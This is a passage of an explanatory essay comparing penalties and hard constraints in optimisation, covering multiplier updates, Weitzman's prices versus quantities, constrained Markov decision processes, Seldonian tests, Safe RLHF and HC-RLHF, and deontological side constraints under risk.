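With λ = 1/√3 and τ = 10, the minimum is again exactly π/6. The quadratic term turns that point from a maximum into a minimum. Because λ already balances the slopes at the limit, τ doesn't have to keep growing.

These methods put the minimum in the right place, but an optimiser may not find it. With τ = 10, an optimiser that starts close to π/2 and takes small downhill steps will still end up at π/2.

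### Updating the multiplier during training

The augmented Lagrangian needs the multiplier, which the designer seldom knows in advance. A training algorithm can estimate it along the way. Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting λ at zero and repeating three steps:

1. Measure the current model's cost and subtract the limit.
2. Multiply the result by a step size and add it to λ. If λ would fall below zero, set it to zero.
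3. Change the model's parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss plus λ times the cost.

λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model has room to spare. If the step size for λ is zero, λ never changes and the method becomes a fixed penalty.

The factory's regulator could do the same with a price on damage. Suppose the damage limit is 12.5, the step size is 0.02, and the owner adjusts fully to each new price. At a price of zero, the owner makes 10 units and does 50 of damage, which is 37.5 over the limit, so the price rises to 0.75. The owner then makes 5.7 units and does 16.3 of damage, and the price rises to 0.83. Further rounds bring the price towards 1 and the output towards 5. The regulator can do this from the damage readings alone, without knowing the owner's gain curve.

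On the cosine example, these updates don't settle. Degrave and Korshunova explain in a second post that λ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it is still large when the cost drops below it. λ then pushes the cost much too low before shrinking back to zero. At that point the limit again has no effect on the optimiser, and the cycle repeats.

John Platt and Alan Barr had published a remedy in the 1980s. In step 3, the algorithm uses λ plus a multiple of the current excess, so the pressure to reduce the cost eases as soon as the cost falls. This damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian. With it, Ramirez and colleagues' optimiser reached the correct *x* at every limit they tested. The designer must also choose this multiple, but according to Degrave and Korshunova it affects only how quickly the algorithm reaches a solution, not which one.

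A simpler method is to correct any violation first and reduce the loss only while the model is within the limit. This works for both shapes of curve. But each correction may undo progress on the loss, and the method works poorly when training on random samples of data, because one sample may violate the limit even when the whole dataset satisfies it.

### The cost of finding a coefficient

Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment to show how much work it can take to choose a fixed coefficient. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its weights to be active. The penalty was a coefficient times the share of active weights. They started with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried a value between the closest low and high coefficients they had found.

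| Run | Coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They stopped after seven full training runs because the last result was within one percentage point of the target, although it still exceeded the limit. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method needed one run. In their own timings, updating a multiplier slowed such a run by less than 2%.

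The experiment supports their point about the number of runs, but not their claim that overshooting the limit hurt performance. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, including the one that left only a quarter of the weights active.

A different test does show a loss of accuracy. A simple classifier had to give one of its two classes an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values between 0 and 100, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for updating a multiplier. None of the fixed coefficients brought the average to exactly 70%. Coefficients up to 1 left it at 54% or less, and the next one, 2.15, raised it to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. The updated multiplier met the 70% target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at 84% accuracy.

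They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a coefficient that worked. The updated multiplier settled at 1.83, within that range. The test therefore shows that a step size is much easier to choose than a coefficient, but it does not rule out that some coefficient would have worked.

### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed weighted sums only when a requirement is non-negotiable, and they give three reasons. First, there may be no coefficient that leads to the constrained optimum. Second, where there is one, finding it may take many training runs. Third, penalties make it harder to hold developers accountable, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, while raising a constraint level openly changes the problem. For example, if developers require a language model to give no unsafe responses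 but train it with a penalty, it may give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, and nobody will have stated that this trade was acceptable.

The accountability argument is weaker than the mathematical one because it is about what developers disclose. A developer who uses a penalty could still publish a target and test the model against it, but only a constraint requires them to name one.

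Ramirez and colleagues also answer several objections to constrained training. One is that fixed penalties are simple to use and often work well enough, which they accept when the designer needs only an acceptable trade-off. Another is that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when the algorithm estimates the cost from small samples. They reply that a fixed penalty faces the same noisy, non-convex problem and moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. This reply is only partly convincing, because updating a multiplier can add oscillations, and they admit that damping brings extra settings to tune. They also concede that a model that respects a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data, but note that a penalty gives no better assurance.

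The objection Ramirez and colleagues accept most fully is that some costs have no natural threshold. If a designer only wants less of something, a hard limit draws a sharper line than the problem justifies. The river is an example when its damage rises smoothly. A damage limit of 12.5 forbids 12.6 and treats 12.4 as harmless, although the two are almost equally bad. A penalty of 1 per unit of damage counts the actual harm in both cases. They therefore recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements, and they regard the choice as a decision about the problem, not the algorithm.

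### Charges and caps when the gain is uncertain

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compares penalties and constraints, in the form of charges and caps, for a regulator who doesn't know the producer's costs. He points out that with full information and the usual convexity, every cap has an equivalent charge, and finding the right charge takes the same information as finding the right cap. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from uncertainty.

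Suppose the factory's gain from the next unit is 10 + θ − *q*, where θ (theta) is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The owner knows θ, but the regulator must set a charge per unit or a cap without knowing it. If the damage is *q*²/2, the best output is 6 when θ is +2 and 4 when it is −2. A cap of 5 holds output at 5 in both cases, while a charge of 5 leads to an output of 7 or 3. Both policies miss the best output by one unit in each case, because the cap prevents any response to θ and the charge produces twice the right response.

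The table repeats the calculation for a river where damage rises more steeply and one where it rises more gently. In each row, the regulator sets the cap and the charge that would be best if θ were zero. The losses are averages, measured against the best output for each θ.

| Damage | Best output | Output under cap | Output under charge | Loss under cap | Loss under charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
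| *q*²/2 | 6 or 4 | 5 | 7 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *q*² | 4 or 2.67 | 3.33 | 5.33 or 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| *q*²/4 | 8 or 5.33 | 6.67 | 8.67 or 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is:

Δ = σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″)

Here σ² is the variance of the producer's marginal cost, *C*″ is the curvature of the producer's cost, and *B*″ is the curvature of the benefit to society. Weitzman writes about desirable goods such as clean air, so applying the formula to the factory means reversing the signs. The factory's cost is minus the owner's gain, which makes *C*″ equal to 1, and its benefit is minus the damage, which makes *B*″ equal to −1, −2 and −½ in the three rows. σ² is the variance of θ, which is 4, so the formula reduces to 2*B*″ + 2. This gives 0, −2 and +1, which are the differences between the two loss columns.

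The cap is better when damage curves more sharply than gain, because mistakes in output then do a lot of harm. Weitzman's examples are pollution that is about to make a river unfit for swimming and an emergency airlift that needs a certain number of flights. Too few flights would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so ordering the flights is safer than offering a price and hoping it attracts the right number. The charge is better when each extra unit does about the same damage, because the regulator can set the charge equal to that damage and let the owner choose the output. But if the owner's marginal gain is nearly flat, a small error in the charge causes a huge change in output. Weitzman suspected that setting prices leads to disaster more often than setting quantities.

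The owner doesn't respond to uncertainty about the damage under either the penalty or the cap, so this uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula unless it is correlated with the gain. If the owner most wants to produce in dry summers, when the river is most fragile, the cap has an additional advantage.

Having many producers favours the charge. Suppose there are four factories instead of one, each a quarter of the size, with independent values of θ. Under a charge, the factories that gain most produce most, and their individual errors partly cancel. For damage of *q*², Weitzman's formula for several producers changes the result from −2 to +1, so the charge is better. He also mentions a hybrid in which the regulator fixes the total and lets firms trade shares of it. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, considers firms that can also save permits or borrow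 them from the future. In his simple model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than this arrangement, and the 1974 formula still determines which of the two it is.

Weitzman's charge is a fixed sum per unit of output. A penalty on the damage itself would do better than either device in the table. With damage of *q*²/2 and a coefficient of 1, the owner makes 6 or 4 units, with no loss. Weitzman left out such penalties because he thought them too complicated for real regulators, though he admitted he had no theoretical reason to exclude them. Someone writing an objective for a computer can include the whole damage curve if they know it. His comparison therefore matters most when the penalty applies to a rough proxy for the harm, such as tonnes of waste.

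It also applies to a multiplier that the algorithm updates during training. Weitzman set aside cases in which planners can keep adjusting their instructions as they learn, but updating a multiplier changes only the price, not the limit. If θ is +2 and the limit is 5 units, the updates will raise the charge from 5 to 7 and hold output at 5, although the best output is now 6.

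## What a constraint guarantees for an agent that acts over time

The factory's owner chose one output and kept to it, but a delivery robot, or a language model that operates business software, makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes its later options. A limit on such an agent's cost can mean several things, because the cost may vary from run to run and may arise while the agent is still learning.

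Researchers usually model the agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a robot's position and battery level, and chooses an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost with a budget *c*:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ *c*

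E[ ] stands for the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. If the agent runs indefinitely, the totals can be infinite, so researchers either give each later step slightly less weight than the one before or use averages per step. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

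### A budget of 0.3

Suppose the agent makes a single decision. A risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. If the agent takes the risky action with probability *p*, its expected reward and expected cost are both *p*. The best policy that meets the constraint therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.3.

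If a penalty replaces the budget, the risky action scores 1 − λ and the safe one scores 0. The best policy always takes the risk when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, both actions score 0 and every policy is equally good. The 30% policy is then optimal, but the reward doesn't favour it over taking the risk every time.

Any finite Markov decision process with a single reward and no budget has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state. So whatever λ the designer chooses, one such policy is optimal for the penalised reward. But in this example, one of the two fixed policies breaks the budget and the other earns nothing. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

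With *n* budgets and finitely many states, some optimal policy randomises in at most *n* states, so a single budget requires randomness in at most one. Even this may be unacceptable, since a company may find it hard to explain why chance decided what a customer saw. But ruling out random policies can eliminate the whole gain, as it does here. Szepesvári adds that even checking whether any fixed policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. An agent with a memory that faces the same choice repeatedly can instead take the risk on exactly three decisions in every ten.

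These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with budgets. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of goals that includes constrained problems, and shows that no stationary reward, one that depends only on the state and the action, can express this class. Its solution is a game in which the reward changes in response to the policy. The objection therefore applies to fixed rewards over the original states, and a designer can get around it by changing the reward over time or by adding information to the state, such as how much of the budget the agent has spent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions a goal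 must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without trying to affirm or refute it.

### Why the right price can leave the policy undecided

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict the 30% example. As in the factory problem, each price λ gives a ceiling on what the agent can earn within its budget. The theorem states that for constrained Markov decision processes, the lowest ceiling equals the best reward the budget allows. In the example, the ceiling is the largest value of *p* − λ(*p* − 0.3):

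| λ | Policies that reach the maximum | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always take the risk | 0.65 |
| 1 | Every policy | 0.3 |
| 2 | Never take the risk | 0.6 |

The lowest ceiling is 0.3, which is what the 30% policy earns, so the theorem holds. A penalty weight of 1 gives the best policy's value but doesn't identify that policy, because every other policy reaches the same maximum.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in a realistic task. A robot patrols two outer rooms joined by a central one. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer room and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. The best policy chooses with equal probability between the two moves available in each room, so the robot spends a third of its time in each. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1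 for each step in the centre and rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ for each step in the respective outer rooms. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the robot spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the outer rooms. If either is above 1, the robot goes to the outer room with the higher reward and stays there. If both equal 1, all policies give the same total reward.

The proof of the theorem explains why there is no gap and why ties occur. Expected reward is not a dome-shaped function of a policy's action probabilities, so the result for convex problems doesn't apply directly. Paternain and colleagues instead describe each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are then both weighted sums of these shares.

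The agent can also mix any two sets of shares by tossing a coin at the start and following one policy or the other for the whole run. Szepesvári shows that a policy with no memory gets the same shares if, in each state, it chooses each action in proportion to that action's share of the time spent there. Where the trade-off curve would otherwise bend the wrong way, as in the cosine example, mixing policies replaces the bend with a straight line between two points that a penalty can reach. But a penalty whose slope matches the line gives every point on it the same score, which produces the tie.

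The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that keeps its cost strictly within the budget. Paternain and colleagues show that it holds approximately for neural networks that can imitate any policy to within an error ε in every state. The shares of time may then be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma) is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times ε, so small errors matter more for agents that plan far ahead.

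### Average, likely and certain limits

A budget can hold on average, with high probability, in every run, or during training as well as afterwards. The three policies below all have an average cost of 0.3 per run:

| Cost of a run | Average cost | Runs that cost more than 0.3 | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.3 | None | 0.3 |
| 1 with probability 30%, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 30% | 1 |
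| 100 with probability 0.3%, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 100 |

A constrained Markov decision process limits only the average cost, so it permits all three. In the last row, the average cost is 0.003 × 100 = 0.3. If 1,000 people each run that agent once, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them suffers the cost of 100.

A constraint on an average can also let good done in one situation offset harm done in another. In an example adapted from Szepesvári, an agent that starts on the right always does 1 unit of good. An agent that starts on the left can do nothing or earn a reward of 1 by doing 1 unit of harm. The constraint is that expected good must at least equal expected harm. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the agent may do harm in a third of those runs. If half of runs start on the left, it may do harm in all of those. How often the agent may harm people on the left therefore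 depends on how often it helps people on the right.

A high-probability limit restricts how many runs may go over budget. If at most 1% of runs may cost more than 0.3, the policy that sometimes costs 1 fails and the one that sometimes costs 100 passes, because the size of an overrun doesn't affect whether a policy meets the limit. Such limits can also be hard to train for. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), also led by Paternain, defines safety as the agent staying in a safe region with high probability while it operates. The paper finds no straightforward way to optimise a policy for this, so it limits a long-run average instead.

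A limit on every run permits only the policy that always costs 0.3. To meet such a limit, an agent may need to track the cost it has accumulated. Suppose each run contains ten of the risky-or-safe choices and the limit on total cost is 3. An agent that takes each risk with probability 30% has an average total cost of 3 but exceeds the limit in about 35% of runs. An agent that takes three risks and then always chooses the safe option gets the same average reward and never exceeds the limit. This works because the agent knows what each action will cost and always has a zero-cost alternative.

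These limits apply to the finished policy, and the agent may also incur costs while it learns. An agent that doesn't know which of two actions is risky may have to try both. An agent trained with a multiplier that starts at zero ignores the cost at first. This is harmless in a simulator but would do harm on a real river. A designer who needs the agent to stay within the budget during training can have it learn from records of an existing policy instead of experimenting.

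### Testing a policy before anyone uses it

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that return a solution only if it passes a statistical test. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy:

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

*D* is the data, *a*(*D*) is the solution the algorithm returns, and *g* is a measure of undesirable behaviour, such as the average cost minus the budget. δ (delta) is the largest acceptable probability of failure, for example 5%. This probability comes from chance in which data the designer collected. If many hospitals used the algorithm on their own patients' records, no more than about 5% of them should get a policy that breaks the limit. The limit can still be on an average, so the algorithm may return a policy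 with a 0.3% chance of a cost of 100.

Most Seldonian algorithms work in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on *g* that should hold with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

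The test needs separate data because a search through many candidates tends to find some that look safe only by luck. The algorithm doesn't need to know the probability distribution behind the data, but the test data must come from the same distribution the policy will face in use. If the hospital tested the policy on adults' records and then used it to treat children, the bound would no longer apply.

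When the algorithm finds no solution, the user can keep the existing system. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, points out that an algorithm that never returns a solution counts as Seldonian. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the algorithm is useful, so the user also needs to know how often it finds a solution. The framework treats "No Solution Found" as safe, but keeping the existing system is only as safe as that system.

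The method for calculating the bound matters most when disasters are rare. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and the candidate has a 0.4% chance of a cost of 100. Its average cost is 0.4, so it should fail. But 500 test runs have a 13% chance of containing no disaster. All the recorded costs are then zero, and Student's *t*-test, a standard method, gives an upper bound of zero. This candidate would pass 13% of the time, although δ was 5%. The *t*-test assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is badly wrong here. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

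Hoeffding's inequality requires only a known range for the cost, not a normal distribution. But if the cost can be anything from 0 to 100, a candidate would need about 166,000 test runs, all with zero cost, to show that its average cost is below 0.3.

In one test, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability. The user had to specify this kind of unfairness first, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solutions it returns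 but can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### Language models with a separate cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a score. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer response A to response B is:

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

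A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, training may produce a model that refuses too many requests or one that helps with dangerous ones.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harm. It then maximises the average reward, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training to keep the average cost at or below zero. The limit applies to an average over all prompts. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero and the model meets the limit.

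Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, object that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a Seldonian test. It sets some prompts aside, trains the model on the rest, and then calculates:

upper bound = average cost + *t* · (standard deviation)/√*m*

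Here *m* is the number of test responses, and *t* is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large sample. Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 100 test responses, the upper bound is about +0.15, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 1,000 responses, the bound is about −0.02, and the same model passes.

A model trained to meet the limit exactly would usually fail this test, so HC-RLHF trains it to keep its average cost plus a safety margin within the limit. A larger test set allows a smaller margin. In the example with 1,000 responses, the model needs an average cost of −0.08 or lower to pass. Chittepu and colleagues also enlarge the margin because training checks the cost many times on the same data, which makes the model look safer than it is.

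The HC-RLHF paper reports tests on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. In these tests, HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. "Safe" here means that the average output of the learned cost model is within the limit for prompts like those in the test. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the cost model or users who deliberately write unusual prompts.

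Another weakness is that comparisons don't fix the zero point of the cost scale. The formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. But it would turn an average cost of −1, which meets the limit, into 4, which doesn't. Safe RLHF addresses this with extra training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Unlike a limit on tonnes of waste, a limit of zero on this scale means little until someone checks which responses score above and below it.

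### What training returns

Training may not produce the best policy for the written objective. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a robot whose objective penalises harming people. Most reinforcement learning algorithms can't guarantee an optimal solution from limited data, so they could still return a worse one that harms someone despite the penalty.

One experiment simulated a patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy decided how much insulin the patient should inject before a meal, and the reward included large penalties for dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm used records from an existing treatment policy to estimate how well other policies would perform, and returned the one with the best estimate. Across 200 trials, it often returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm, which kept the existing treatment until it had enough evidence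 to change it, never did, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The standard algorithm failed even though its objective penalised the harm, because it relied on estimates based on too little data.

Adjusting a multiplier during training can cause a different failure, as the 30% example shows. Suppose λ starts at zero and, after each decision, changes by 0.3 times the cost minus the budget of 0.3. The agent takes the risk whenever λ is below 1. It first takes the risk five times in a row, which raises λ to 1.05. After one safe action, it settles into a pattern of three risks in every ten decisions. Its average cost approaches 0.3, although it never makes up for the early excess. But the agent never has a policy of taking the risk 30% of the time. At any λ it either always takes the risk or never does, so a designer who stops the updates is left with one of those two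 policies.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and its reward comes close to the best possible. The guarantee doesn't apply to the policy at any single moment. Two years earlier, the same researchers had claimed that algorithms of this type converge to the optimal solution, but the later result shows that this isn't true in general.

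Their remedy is to train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input and to keep updating the multipliers after training. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen short. They tested this on a patrol of four regions that required at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the requirements. Szepesvári instead suggests updating the multiplier much faster than the policy. Nearly all the papers he knew of that used two speeds updated the policy faster, and in his simulation that approach left the policy swinging between extremes. He had not seen a complete proof that his version works.

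This problem may be less severe for language models, because their objective usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which breaks ties. Suppose the reference policy takes the risk half the time and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. The best policy then takes the risk 50% of the time when λ is 1, 30% when λ is 1.085 and 12% when λ is 1.2. A correct multiplier now exists, but small changes in it have large effects, so a developer who stops training while λ is still changing could end up with a model well over its budget. HC-RLHF tests the finished model, so it can detect such an overrun.

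## Limits that no gain may outweigh

The budgets in the previous section allow a certain amount of harm, and a penalty allows any amount if the gain is large enough. But many people think that some acts, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. An absolute limit like this is easy to state but hard to apply when nobody knows for certain whether an action will break it.

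### Side constraints

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described rights as side constraints. A side constraint limits what each agent may do without giving agents the goal of reducing the total number of violations. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. If rights were goals, the sheriff would seem to have good reason to carry out the execution, but a side constraint forbids it.

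Similarly, suppose an agent can prevent five murders by committing one:

| Choice | Murders by the agent | Murders by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Commit one | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 |

Suppose an agent can prevent five murders only by committing one. If the objective subtracts λ for every murder by anyone, the penalty is λ if the agent commits the murder and 5λ if it refuses. Raising λ widens this gap, which strengthens the case for committing the murder. A cap of zero on all murders doesn't help either, because neither choice meets it. To write a side constraint, the designer has to count only the agent's own violations.

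Even giving a limit priority over any gain may not stop the agent from violating it. Suppose the agent expects to commit five murders later unless it commits one now. An objective that adds up the agent's violations over time, as the costs in a constrained Markov decision process do, favours committing one now, whereas a limit that applies to each action separately forbids it.

If violations are so bad, it seems strange to forbid an act that would minimise them. Nozick answered this objection with Kant's principle that we may not use people merely as means, even to protect others.

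### Three ways to make a limit absolute

A designer can try to make a limit absolute in three ways:

- **A forbidden set** removes certain actions, and the optimiser maximises the gain over the rest.
- **An infinite penalty** keeps every action but subtracts an infinite amount for a violation.
- **Lexical priority** ranks the objectives. The optimiser minimises violations, and uses the gain only to break ties. The name comes from the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

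These devices agree if every action either certainly breaks the limit or certainly doesn't, and at least one doesn't. They differ if every option is risky. Suppose a cautious action has a 1% chance of a violation and a gain of 10, while a bold one has a 2% chance and a gain of 1,000:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Forbid certain violations | Bold |
| Forbid any chance of a violation | Neither |
| Infinite penalty | Tie, because both have an expected score of minus infinity |
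| Lexical priority | Cautious |

An infinite penalty makes all options with any chance of causing the harm equally bad, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. For the same reason, it penalises harm to one victim as much as harm to a million.

A large finite penalty can have the same effect as lexical priority when outcomes are certain. If the gain is always between 0 and 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 ensures that no gain outweighs a violation that is sure to happen. But the bold action's 2% risk of a violation lowers its expected score by only about 20, so the optimiser chooses it.

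### The problem of risk

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolute limits cannot deal with uncertainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory that gives one kind of reason lexical priority over another. It runs as follows:

1. Some kind of act is wrong however much good it does.
2. Almost every action has some chance of being an act of that kind, and almost none is certain to be.
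3. The limit must therefore apply to any chance above zero, only to certainty, or to any chance above some threshold.
4. If it applies to any chance above zero, it forbids almost everything.
5. If it applies only to certainty, it almost never forbids anything.
6. If it applies above a threshold, it can permit each of several actions but forbid doing them all.

If breaking a promise is always wrong and even the smallest risk of breaking one counts, then every action is wrong, because it might break a promise you have forgotten.

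Lexical priority does not forbid every option, because some option always has the lowest risk. But the lower-priority objective then has almost no influence, because it only decides between options with exactly equal risk, and such ties are rare. Huemer gives the example of someone who thinks a great work of art is worth more than large improvements to the lives of any number of poor people. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, this person should give all their charitable donations to artists, because more funding always raises the chance of one.

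A threshold lets the gain matter when the risk is small, but small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is 5% and an agent performs an action every week with an independent 0.1% chance of a violation. The chance of at least one violation in 52 weeks is:

1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5.07%

The rule permits the action every week but forbids the plan of doing it for a year. Lee-Stronach states the objection in *Morality, Uncertainty*: the verdict depends on whether we describe the same acts separately or together.

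A rule can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both without contradiction. In Huemer's example, cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, so whether it is safe to cut one depends on whether you cut the other. Each weekly action, by contrast, has the same risk and benefit whatever the agent does in other weeks.

Ignoring very small risks leads to a similar difficulty. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. For instance, an agent that ignores risks below 0.5% would count a 1% chance of an accident, but could ignore the same accident if it split it into ten kinds, each with a 0.1% chance.

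### Replies

One reply is to apply the threshold to whole plans. The agent could then perform the weekly action for 51 weeks, but not 52. Huemer objects that this would prohibit almost any criminal justice system. Suppose the courts' total risk of ever punishing an innocent person may not exceed 5%, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000. The total risk could exceed 5% after 1,026 convictions. If each jury has its own limit instead, the standard of proof depends on the jury's past convictions. A jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%.

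Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual, so that a large court system can operate as long as no defendant faces too high a risk. This sets no limit on the number of victims. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man with a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the threshold is 10% per person, the rule forbids the shooting but permits the soldier to destroy a city.

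Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, because agents may know their own intentions for certain. Smith and Jackson doubt that agents have this certainty. Huemer adds that an agent can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, so uncertainty remains.

Lee-Stronach agrees that fixed thresholds fail, and gives another reason. If every available act exceeds the threshold, the rule forbids them all equally, even when one is much less wrong than the others. He instead defends lexical priority applied to expected values, and proves that it meets his conditions for an acceptable rule. These conditions require the rule to permit some risky acts, but they don't require it to consider the good an act does except to break ties. Lexical priority therefore meets them even though the lower objective still has almost no influence on the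 choice.

Lee-Stronach also proposes a less strict rule, which puts a ceiling on the value of any good that comes from doing wrong. If the ceiling is 900 and a violation counts as a loss of 1,000, no benefit can justify a certain violation. But a 10% risk of a violation counts as a loss of only 100, so a benefit worth 500 can justify it. Each additional person helped adds less value as the total approaches the ceiling. His explanation is that the value of doing good partly depends on not doing wrong to achieve it.

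Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute limits. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight *W*, one with probability *p* has the weight *pW*. With *W* = 1,000, each week's 0.1% risk has a weight of 1, and 52 weeks have a weight of 52 whether the agent considers them separately or together. But this makes the limit a penalty with a large coefficient, as in the penalised objective, so a gain above 1,000 justifies a violation that is sure to happen.

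Threshold deontology makes a similar concession, because its limits hold only until enough good is at stake. Huemer notes that Nozick seems to treat rights as absolute but nearly withdraws this in a footnote. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick for sliding from the view that rights hold "to some extent" to the view that they hold "entirely".

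### Ranked objectives in reinforcement learning

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that maximise one reward and use the next to choose among the policies that do so. One family estimates the future safety and task rewards of each action. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimated safety reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among them by estimated task reward.

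Suppose a delivery robot has three speeds:

| Speed | Expected harm | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.010 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.012 | 10 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 100 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, only the slow speed is close enough to the safest option. With a tolerance of 0.005, the medium speed also qualifies, and the robot chooses it for its higher reward. The tolerance therefore lets the lower-priority objective affect the choice by allowing a little extra harm.

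Skalse and colleagues prove that these algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy under several assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and either later rewards must count for less or every run must end. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, and designers generally can't know that difference in advance. Read literally, this condition excludes exact ties, but under strict priority the task reward matters only when there is a tie, so the condition presumably refers to nonzero differences.

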